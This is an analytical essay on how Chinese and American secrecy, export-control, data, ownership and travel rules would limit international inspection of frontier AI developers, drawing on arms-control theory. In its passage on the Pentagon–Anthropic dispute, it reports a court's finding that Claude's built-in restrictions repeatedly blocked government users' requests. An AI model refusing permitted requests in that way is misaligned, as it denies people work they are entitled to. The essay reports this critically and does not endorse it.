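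*China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (China Justice Observer, 2024) reports that bodies with classification authority have had to list their secret matters since September 2024. The lists should make classification decisions more consistent, but they may not help an outside firm much. The law requires officials to publish the underlying rules on scope only among those concerned, who may not include a private developer.

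Enterprises and private citizens have the same general duty as officials to keep state secrets. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* explains that the revision mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. A company that works on weapons research or builds secret information systems must pass a review and obtain a secrecy qualification. An agency that hires a company for secret work must also sign a confidentiality agreement with it. So a Chinese AI firm with a defence contract is in much the same position as an American one.

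The two countries differ in how they treat a developer's independent research. In 2015, China's Ministry of Science and Technology and its secrecy administration issued rules on scientific secrets that apply to organisations and individuals with no power to classify information. If such an organisation produces something that ought to be a state secret, it must protect the information and then apply for classification to a higher body if it has one, or otherwise to the ministry responsible for its field or the provincial science department. One ground for classification is that disclosure would reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology.

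The American developer in the earlier example could keep its grid-attack method as a trade secret, but a Chinese developer that made the same discovery would arguably have to ask officials to classify it. The competitiveness ground could cover even a method that had no military use and only made training much cheaper. It is unclear how often private AI firms apply for classification, and a firm that wants to sell its technology abroad has an obvious reason not to.

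Computing logs raise a separate problem because they might become a state secret when put together. The 2024 law requires officials to guard against leaks that arise when someone combines data from several sources, and it requires organisations to protect data that become a state secret once combined. One cluster's log for one day might reveal little, but the complete logs of every large cluster in a province might show how much computing China could use in a war. An international body would need records that complete to rule out undeclared training.

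The revision also mentions "work secrets". These are matters that an organisation produces or obtains while carrying out its functions, and that would do some harm if disclosed but are not state secrets. The law leaves their management to separate rules. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* criticises the term as lacking a clear definition, while Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* reads it as applying mainly to government agencies and related entities. If a developer sent its test results to a ministry, the ministry might treat its copy as a work secret. The developer's own copy would presumably remain a trade secret, so an international body would do better to ask the developer for the results.

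China can share even state secrets with foreigners. The 2010 version of the law required a confidentiality agreement and approval from a central ministry or provincial department. The current version leaves the procedure to other state rules. A developer could not share state secrets on its own authority, but China could use the procedure to share them under an agreement it had signed.

### When a trade secret becomes a state secret

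China's State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises the companies that the central government owns, has rules that expressly cover a company's trade secret becoming a state secret. Its *Interim Regulations on the Protection of Commercial Secrets of Central State-Owned Enterprises* (2010) use "commercial secret" for the Chinese term that others translate as "trade secret". Under the regulations, any company information that falls within the scope of state secrets must be protected as a state secret. If that scope changes, commercial secrets that "need to be reclassified as state secrets must be classified as state secrets", through the legal procedures.

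A training log at such a company could therefore change status simply because officials had revised a list. The regulations still allow for ordinary trade secrets, which a central enterprise can show to outside auditors or technical assessors who sign a confidentiality agreement. Groffman, a lawyer quoted in Law.asia's *SASAC and State Council tinker with definitions of secrets* (2010), welcomed the reminder that not everything confidential in a state-owned firm is a state secret, because the penalties for misusing state secrets are much heavier.

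The regulations apply only to central state-owned enterprises, such as China Telecom, which trains its own large models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai are not central state-owned enterprises, so SASAC's rule on reclassification does not apply to them.

One article of China's 2026 trade secret provisions states that commercial information which is a state secret comes under the State Secrets Law. The article applies to any business, whoever owns it, but it does not make anything a state secret and includes no procedure for reclassifying a firm's files. To reclassify a private developer's training log, officials would have to rely on the State Secrets Law and the rules made under it.

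### Xue Feng and Stern Hu

Two criminal cases from before the revision show how uncertain the status of company information can be. Xue Feng, an American geologist born in China, worked for IHS, an energy consultancy based in Colorado. He arranged for IHS to pay about $228,500 for a database with the locations of more than 30,000 oil and gas wells belonging to the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation. Companies in the oil industry routinely trade this kind of information, and Xue said he believed the database was a commercial product.

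Chinese police detained him in November 2007. In July 2010 a Beijing court convicted him of a state secrets offence and sentenced him to eight years in prison. According to his defenders, officials had classified the database only after the sale. He lost his appeal in 2011, and China released and deported him in April 2015.

Late classification was no defence, partly because of a 2001 Supreme People's Court interpretation of the criminal law. Under that interpretation, someone who supplies an unmarked item to a foreign organisation can be guilty of supplying a state secret if they knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security and interests. The same offence covers "intelligence", meaning undisclosed matters of that kind that nobody has designated as secret.

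An engineer who handed a foreign inspector a log with no secrecy mark would have reason to worry, because the secrecy administration could appraise the log months later. The comparison with Xue has limits, since Xue bought data from a state-owned company for a private firm without the Chinese government's consent. A treaty inspection would have that consent, which ought to protect the engineer if the treaty or the official escort made clear which records it covered.

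In Stern Hu's case, by contrast, a state secrets accusation became a trade secrets one. Hu, an Australian citizen, ran the Shanghai office of the mining company Rio Tinto and took part in its iron ore price talks with Chinese steelmakers. On 5 July 2009 the authorities detained him and three Chinese colleagues on suspicion of stealing state secrets. About five weeks later, prosecutors formally arrested them on lesser allegations of bribery and infringing trade secrets.

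The secrets included Chinese steelmakers' plans for the price talks and for cutting production. The change of label mattered because supplying state secrets abroad could bring a life sentence, while infringing trade secrets then carried a maximum of seven years. In March 2010 a Shanghai court sentenced Hu to ten years in all, combining terms of seven years for bribery and five for the trade secrets. It excluded even Australian diplomats from the part of the trial that dealt with the secrets. SASAC issued its rules for central enterprises four days before the sentence.

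Prosecutors may have dropped the graver allegation because of diplomatic pressure or because they lacked the evidence for it. In either case, the same commercial information had led to suspicion of a state secrets offence in July and a trade secrets charge later. A company could not have known from the information alone which law would apply. Backer (2010), a law professor writing about that spring's revision of the State Secrets Law, suggested that letting officials decide afterwards what counts as a secret creates uncertainty that might impede global business.

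The lists and marking rules now in force should make such surprises rarer inside government bodies. They help a private AI firm less, because officials can still appraise information after the event.

### Data for foreign authorities

The Chinese state can control a developer's files even if they are not state secrets. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, prohibits organisations and individuals in China from giving any data stored there, sensitive or not, to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million and the possible loss of its business licence if the consequences are serious.

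The approval requirement would clearly cover a subpoena from an American court. It is less clear whether it would cover an international body that makes capability findings. Such a body would be neither a court nor a police force, and if China were a member, it would be odd to call the body "foreign". But its findings might lead to penalties against a state or a company, and it might pass evidence to national prosecutors, so Chinese officials could argue that it was effectively enforcing law. A developer that received a request from such a body would probably ask for approval rather than test whether the requirement applied, because asking is a small burden compared with losing its licence.

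Article 36 also directs the authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, so it would be a weak excuse for refusing an inspection that China had accepted by treaty. It is a much stronger barrier to informal cooperation, such as a foreign safety institute asking a company for its test records. Removing the article would not give foreign inspectors access to every file, since Chinese authorities withheld audit papers from American inspectors for years before it existed.

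Under China's data export rules, a company must pass a security assessment by the cyberspace regulator before sending "important data" abroad, whether the recipient is a customer, a court or an international organisation. Letting someone abroad search data held in China also counts as an export. Since 2024, companies have had to treat data as important for this purpose only if officials have notified them or published a description of it, which gives developers clearer warning than they get under the State Secrets Law.

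### The talks on advanced models

In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials considered much tighter controls aimed directly at AI. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes about a month of meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce and attended by the state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks, and neither the ministries nor the companies responded to it.

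According to the sources, participants discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and more open, including some unreleased models. One source said officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Officials were reportedly worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos against China.

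The ministry's published proposal, issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October, was narrower. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies subject to export bans or restrictions, in a revision that also covers biomedicine and solar power. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) gives the tests for large-model technology, such as training with 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the world's top ten in assessments that the draft does not name.

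The hypothetical 90-day run described earlier would use about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the first figure of 10²⁶. It would reach that figure after about 145 days on the same 20,000 chips at the same utilisation. A shorter run could still come under the controls if the model was large enough or ranked high enough, and a developer cannot fully predict the model's ranking when training begins.

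The draft does not cover most ordinary use by foreigners. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Commerce's June order to Anthropic did not make this distinction.

Since 16 October companies have had to register certain transfers, including the sale of technology to foreigners, licences for its use abroad and deals that give a foreign entity effective control. This requirement already applies while the ministries work on the catalogue, for which public comments closed on 15 November. The October measures do not make leaking AI technology an offence or limit who may fund start-ups, but prosecutors could use existing law if the leaked technology was already a state secret.

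The ministry's central test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The draft controls would not cover inspectors from an international body who sent test questions to a Chinese model over the internet. But the developer would probably need permission to give them a copy of the weights to run on the body's own computers abroad.

It is less certain whether reading a log at the developer's office in Hangzhou would count as an export. China's general rules on technology exports cover transfers abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and an inspection is not obviously any of these. Unlike the American deemed export rule, the draft does not appear to treat a foreigner's reading of a file inside the country as an export, though inspectors might need permission to take detailed notes home. China's separate Export Control Law, which covers military and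 dual-use items, also applies when a Chinese company provides controlled technology to a foreign organisation or individual. If the government put frontier models on that law's control list, even reading the log in Hangzhou might need a licence.

Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks the draft reflects a preference for keeping intellectual property and research in China while selling access abroad. Under that approach, an international body could test how a finished model behaves, but would have much less evidence about how the developer trained it or whether it was developing a stronger one.

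### Models that anyone can download

Chinese developers publish far more than their American rivals. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that most Chinese AI labs release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An international body can test such a model without the consent of the developer or the state. It can run the weights on its own computers, remove the safeguards and repeat its tests as often as it likes. For finding out what that particular model can do, this is better access than an American company normally gives outsiders.

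The October draft largely protects the open release of models. It excludes technology that developers have already made public and offers automatic licences for open-source releases. On 22 October an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The announcement came less than a week after the ministries published their proposal, which is good evidence that they did not intend to end open releases.

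A stricter system remains possible. In May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed a system that would require simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones, and would ban publication of the most sensitive frontier models or restrict them to domestic use. The Straits Times found the proposal in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The October draft is much closer to simple filing, though registration already lets officials object before release.

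Open weights also leave gaps in the evidence. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai keep some models closed, and a developer's records about an open model can remain trade secrets or become state secrets. An inspector could download the weights and establish much of what the model can do, but still not know whether the developer stopped training when the treaty required it to.

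## State shareholdings, contracts and travel limits

A government can gain influence over what a developer discloses by buying shares in the firm, buying its products, restricting its engineers' travel or blocking the firm's sale, without classifying anything or requiring an export licence. The training log from the earlier example may remain an ordinary trade secret, but the state may gain a say in who sees it and will have interests of its own that an unwelcome finding by an international body could harm.

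### Government shares in American firms

In early July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* quotes a person familiar with the matter who called the conversations very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to hand over similar stakes, perhaps through accounts that would give American households a share of the gains. A deal would probably need an act of Congress.

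The US government took a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip production. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It therefore has no veto over what Intel discloses. But it has a large paper profit to protect, because Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent by July 2026.

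On similar terms, OpenAI's board would still decide whether to show an auditor a training log. A shareholder with 5 per cent cannot normally overrule the board, but the purchase agreement could give it a veto. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the Trump administration obtained a "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but lets it block decisions such as moving the headquarters. If the government held a share in an AI company that let it block the transfer of records to foreigners, it could stop an inspection without arguing about what counts as an export, as it had to over the June export order.

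Even a stake without a veto gives the state a reason to dislike bad news about the company. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, argues that a government with shares in an AI developer has a conflict of interest and may hesitate to act against the company on safety or competition. If an international body found that OpenAI had trained a model past an agreed limit, and the company lost a tenth of its value, the government's holding would fall by about $4.3 billion. The loss would be small for the US Treasury, but if households held the shares, millions of voters would see it in their own accounts.

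OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also proposed a US-led international forum to set standards for AI. Axios suggests that this could let the government invest without regulating so heavily itself. But the United States would then lead the body setting standards for a company it partly owned.

Investors who spoke to Axios were doubtful about the proposal. Some thought it was a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a political move to gain favour with the administration. If that investor is right, OpenAI is offering the stake because it already depends on officials' goodwill, so it might consult them before admitting foreign inspectors whether or not the deal goes through.

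### The Chinese AI fund and DeepSeek

The Chinese state has invested in DeepSeek through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) from the third phase of the government's semiconductor fund. In July 2026 China's company register listed the AI fund as a shareholder in DeepSeek's main research company, with about 0.28 per cent, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested in the same round.

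DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, led that round and kept control of the company, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more in October, some of it from powerful state-backed institutions. The state's combined holding may now be well above 0.28 per cent.

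The fund cannot control DeepSeek with so few votes, but in China a small holding sometimes comes with special rights. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A director can see documents that ordinary shareholders cannot, and can object to a disclosure before it happens. It is unclear whether the AI fund negotiated anything similar at DeepSeek.

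The fund also has little money at stake in DeepSeek compared with the state's interest in the rest of the industry. DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei on its V4 models, which reportedly run on Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best alternative to Nvidia's. Zhang explains that because developers around the world use DeepSeek's models, adapting them to Chinese chips increases demand for those chips. A finding that forced DeepSeek to stop training would hurt Huawei too, and Chinese officials would probably consider that loss even if the fund owned no shares in DeepSeek.

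### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A military customer has more to lose than a shareholder, because it comes to rely on the model. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes this relationship and how it broke down.

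The contracts left the government holding some of the best evidence about Claude. Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the Pentagon sends to the model, and cannot alter a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before it goes into use, without Anthropic's supervision. So if an international body asked Anthropic what Claude had done in a military operation, the company might not know, except where its own engineers had helped. The Pentagon could decide on its own whether to release its records.

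In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those bans too. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a threat to national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

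Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, though he gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. He formalised the designation on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close". In April the NSA and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos.

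Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. Judge Lin in California first ruled for the company on 26 March, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 27 August she held that the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 was unlawful. That statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it.

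On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply-chain security. It upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, partly because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

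The California ruling gives some reason to discount the refusals. In one incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

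None of this restricts who Anthropic may show its files to. If the company does less military work, it may even hold fewer classified records. But other developers have seen that a dispute with the Pentagon can be expensive. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A developer with large federal contracts would probably hesitate to admit foreign inspectors against officials' wishes, even if no law prohibited it.

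The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to get information from companies. In 2023, the Biden administration used it to require developers to report on their largest training runs. A government that wanted to cooperate with an international body could use such a power to obtain records from a reluctant firm. The government would then have its own copy of the records and could classify its analysis of them.

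### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

The Chinese state increasingly controls foreign travel by engineers who know a developer's methods. Since early 2026 it has restricted trips abroad by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site Internetua. In September the sources added that officials had extended the limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission to go abroad even for a short trip.

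China has long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned firms (정 2026, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, a Korean news report). Officials now apply similar controls to employees of private firms.

These approvals seem to rest on notices to individuals. China has also published exit-and-entry rules, which took effect on 15 September. According to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), a Reuters report, they target breaches of export controls or technology trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens who return to China after committing illegal acts abroad that harm national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years. Shen Yu-chung, an official in Taiwan's government, said the rules "legalize" border practices that previously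 had no legal basis and give enforcement agencies more discretion. Taiwan's government is not a neutral critic of Beijing, but a phrase like "technological security" does leave officials a lot of discretion.

These limits could make it harder for an international body to interview people. The training log might show that a run stopped for nine days, and only the engineers could explain why. If the body wanted to interview them in Geneva, away from their managers and official escorts, China could refuse to let them travel. An engineer who got permission might still speak cautiously if their family at home needed official approval to leave the country. China could also decide which of its AI specialists could work for the body.

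The United States has no comparable system for commercial AI staff. Employees with security clearances must report foreign travel, but a DeepMind or OpenAI engineer without a clearance can normally fly to Geneva without government permission. Export controls may limit what the engineer can tell foreigners there.

### Manus and the movement of capital

The case of Manus shows that a company may remain within China's reach after moving abroad. Manus is an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as web research and report writing by itself. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In May 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees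 and moved to Singapore, which let it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms. Meta bought the company in late December for more than $2 billion.

China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reviewed the purchase and in April 2026 ordered Meta to unwind it. The agency also had some leverage over the founders. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of them from leaving China during the review.

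By mid-June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, calls the split a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border deal. By September the founders were back in charge, but the company's future ownership was still unclear. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

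The order on Manus's ownership also determined who could see its files. Meta had bought the right to examine all of Manus's information, and lost it because China feared that American companies would acquire Chinese talent and intellectual property. If an international body had wanted to inspect Manus that spring, the consent of Meta and of Singapore, where Manus had its headquarters, might not have been enough, because the founders would also have had to consider China's view.

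Separating the companies also destroyed some evidence. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus planned to delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to back it up. Records of what people asked an agent to do, and how well it performed, are useful evidence of its abilities. A state that orders companies to separate could ask them to preserve such records first, but commercial and privacy rules may call for deleting them.

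The United States can also undo foreign purchases. Under US pressure, the Chinese company Kunlun sold Grindr, an American dating app, in 2020. But Grindr was based in California, whereas Manus had left China before Meta bought it.

China also controls outward investment. Since 2018 Chinese companies have had to register investments abroad with the state planning agency, or get its approval if the project is sensitive. These rules also cover investments made through foreign companies that they control. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) presents the tightening of 2026 as a control on both people and money. The investment rules matter more for a developer that hopes to move its research, and with it the decision about inspections, to a country with fewer restrictions than for foreign inspections within China, which officials can block without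 them.

### How well the label "national champion" fits

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that China manages its technology industry much as a company manages a digital platform. It attracts firms with subsidies, regulates how they deal with one another, and then uses strict exit controls to keep what they have built. Zhang calls it naive to see the investment in DeepSeek as a simple attempt to support a national champion. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, also looked beyond single firms in its 2025 study *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, which covers the industry from chips to large language models.

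By contrast, the American debate is largely about how the public might share in the profits of a few successful companies. Donald Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in some form of public fund. Critics warn of waste and corruption like that in China's earlier semiconductor funds. Zhang replies that China has since changed its approach, and that the United States might adopt an old-fashioned state capitalism just as China moves on from it.

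Events since Zhang wrote in June support part of this argument. The travel limits and the Manus order fit the idea of exit controls very well, and they work on companies in which the state owns nothing. But a 0.28 per cent holding cannot by itself ensure that DeepSeek's products suit the state's plans, as Zhang suggested the investment could. Shareholdings alone seem a poor measure of state influence, since by that measure Washington has more influence over Intel than Beijing has over DeepSeek.

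Private ownership is therefore weak evidence that a company is independent of its government, and so is foreign investment. Benchmark's investment didn't protect Manus from the Chinese government, and OpenAI has taken money from MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, while offering shares to the US government. Foreign shareholders may care about a company's secrets, but they can seldom override its home government.

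Open-weight releases are harder to interpret. China has mostly allowed firms to publish their weights, even though a firm that does so gives up control over who uses them, and a government that wanted to hoard its champions' technology would presumably object. Zhang's point about chips offers one explanation, since a free model that runs well on Huawei hardware can win foreign customers for that hardware. On this view, a company can serve the state's interests by giving its model away, though DeepSeek may have published its weights for its own reasons.

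Public disputes are better evidence that the firms have interests of their own. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at great cost and then sued. Chinese companies rarely challenge their government so openly, but they do get into trouble with it. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, another developer of open-weight models, over suspicions that they had passed their users' queries to Claude. The regulator worried that confidential data had reached a foreign company's model. Anthropic had counted more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The state AI fund was already a DeepSeek shareholder when the investigation began, so its stake evidently did not shield the company from the regulator, although a larger one might offer more protection.

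The label "national champion" describes how a state treats a firm, so it can fit a firm that quarrels with its government or disobeys it. DeepSeek fits it fairly well. Anthropic fits it awkwardly, because the government that blacklisted it was defending that decision in court while seeking its help with Mythos. Manus had already left China and found an American buyer when the Chinese government decided the firm was too important to lose.

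For an international body, quarrels between a government and an AI developer may matter more than whether the developer is called a national champion. A developer that distrusts its own government might welcome outside inspectors who could vouch for its good conduct, while the government tries to keep them out. A government might also be more willing to show inspectors the files of a company it has fallen out with than those of a company whose model its armed forces use every day.

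## Why a state refuses inspection: the cost of being seen

Governments have turned inspectors away even when they had no banned weapons to hide and inspectors could have confirmed it. Political scientists have explained these refusals by the risk that an inspection thorough enough to expose cheating will also reveal enough to help an enemy. They developed the theory for weapons, but it also applies to an AI developer whose models an intelligence agency uses.

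### Too little inspection and too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to avoid arms races, even though doing so would save them money. They argue that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

Their model has two states in a dispute. The host could build a new weapon, and the monitor wants to prevent it. In each period the monitor either starts a conflict, such as a war or an arms race, or offers the host a settlement. The host decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in the weapon. If the investment succeeds, everyone finds out and the host can demand better terms from then on. If it fails, the monitor may or may not notice the attempt.

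Under an arms control deal, the monitor rewards the host for not arming and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. In any one period, the chance that cheating costs the host its reward is

λ + τ(1 − λ)

where λ is the chance that the secret investment succeeds and τ is the chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt. Suppose λ is 0.1, τ is 0.5 and the reward is worth 20. The chance is then 0.55, so a cheat expects to lose 11. That deters a host that would gain 10 by cheating, but not one that would gain 14. To deter the second host, the monitor would have to raise τ to about 0.67, probably by sending inspectors.

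Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learn only whether the host is arming, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. The host loses nothing by allowing more inspection until the monitor is satisfied. Fear of cheating therefore can't by itself explain why arms control is rare.

The obstacle is that inspectors also learn other things, such as where the host's defences are weak, and the monitor cannot credibly promise to ignore them. Beyond some level of openness, the monitor would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal, so the host will not open up that far. A deal is possible only if the most openness the host will accept is enough for the monitor to detect cheating. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm and inspect each other, which is closer to the position of the United States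 and China.

Inspectors have to search more thoroughly for things that are small, quick to make or easily mistaken for something harmless. The risk this poses to the state depends on what else is at the site. It is low where civilian firms with no security role own the facilities, and much higher where the armed forces run them. A commercial data centre counts as a low-risk civilian site until an intelligence agency starts running jobs there.

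### Saddam Hussein's palaces

Coe and Vaynman's main historical test is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. After losing the Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its attempt to build nuclear ones. It had suspended these weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

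Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspection to protect his own life and rule. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his bodyguards.

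On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. Iraq had no weapons at these sites when it blocked them, which is good evidence that he was trying to protect the regime. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without this danger, Iraq would have accepted inspection and avoided the war. That is less certain, because Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected, and American officials might have doubted even a very thorough inspection.

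Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Saddam might be worried about his security. An international body could make the same mistake if an AI developer's government refused inspection.

A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspection of its armed forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without any inspection. A government today might likewise keep inspectors away from a national champion's computing logs to hide the fact that half the company's chips were idle.

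Some critics of arms control offer a simpler explanation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states are willing to limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) accepts that proving compliance without helping spies is a real problem, but says the first question is whether adversaries want to negotiate at all. A state that fears exposure should agree to the same limit once inspection reveals less, while a state that wants the capability will find another objection. Negotiators could get some evidence of which explanation applies by offering China or the United States a test that reports only whether a model has passed an agreed threshold.

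### Civilian and military uses

Inspection is more dangerous for the host with some technologies than with others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel, but many military drones look like commercial ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who looks at one use is likely to learn about others.

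| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from about 1970: the superpowers agreed limits | Warships and aircraft: states agreed limits, but relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel production: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: almost no agreements |

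Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table a "dead zone", because inspectors need to look closely and the host has most to lose if they do. Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can end up there. By the 1970s, the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and the armed forces and commercial companies were using satellites for more and more purposes. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed for verification could create an "unacceptable risk".

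Nuclear energy was different because inspectors could check a plant without learning much about the country's other weapons, such as its tanks or aircraft. Outsiders have to go in and check because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear firms. But they also saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack, by letting it confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

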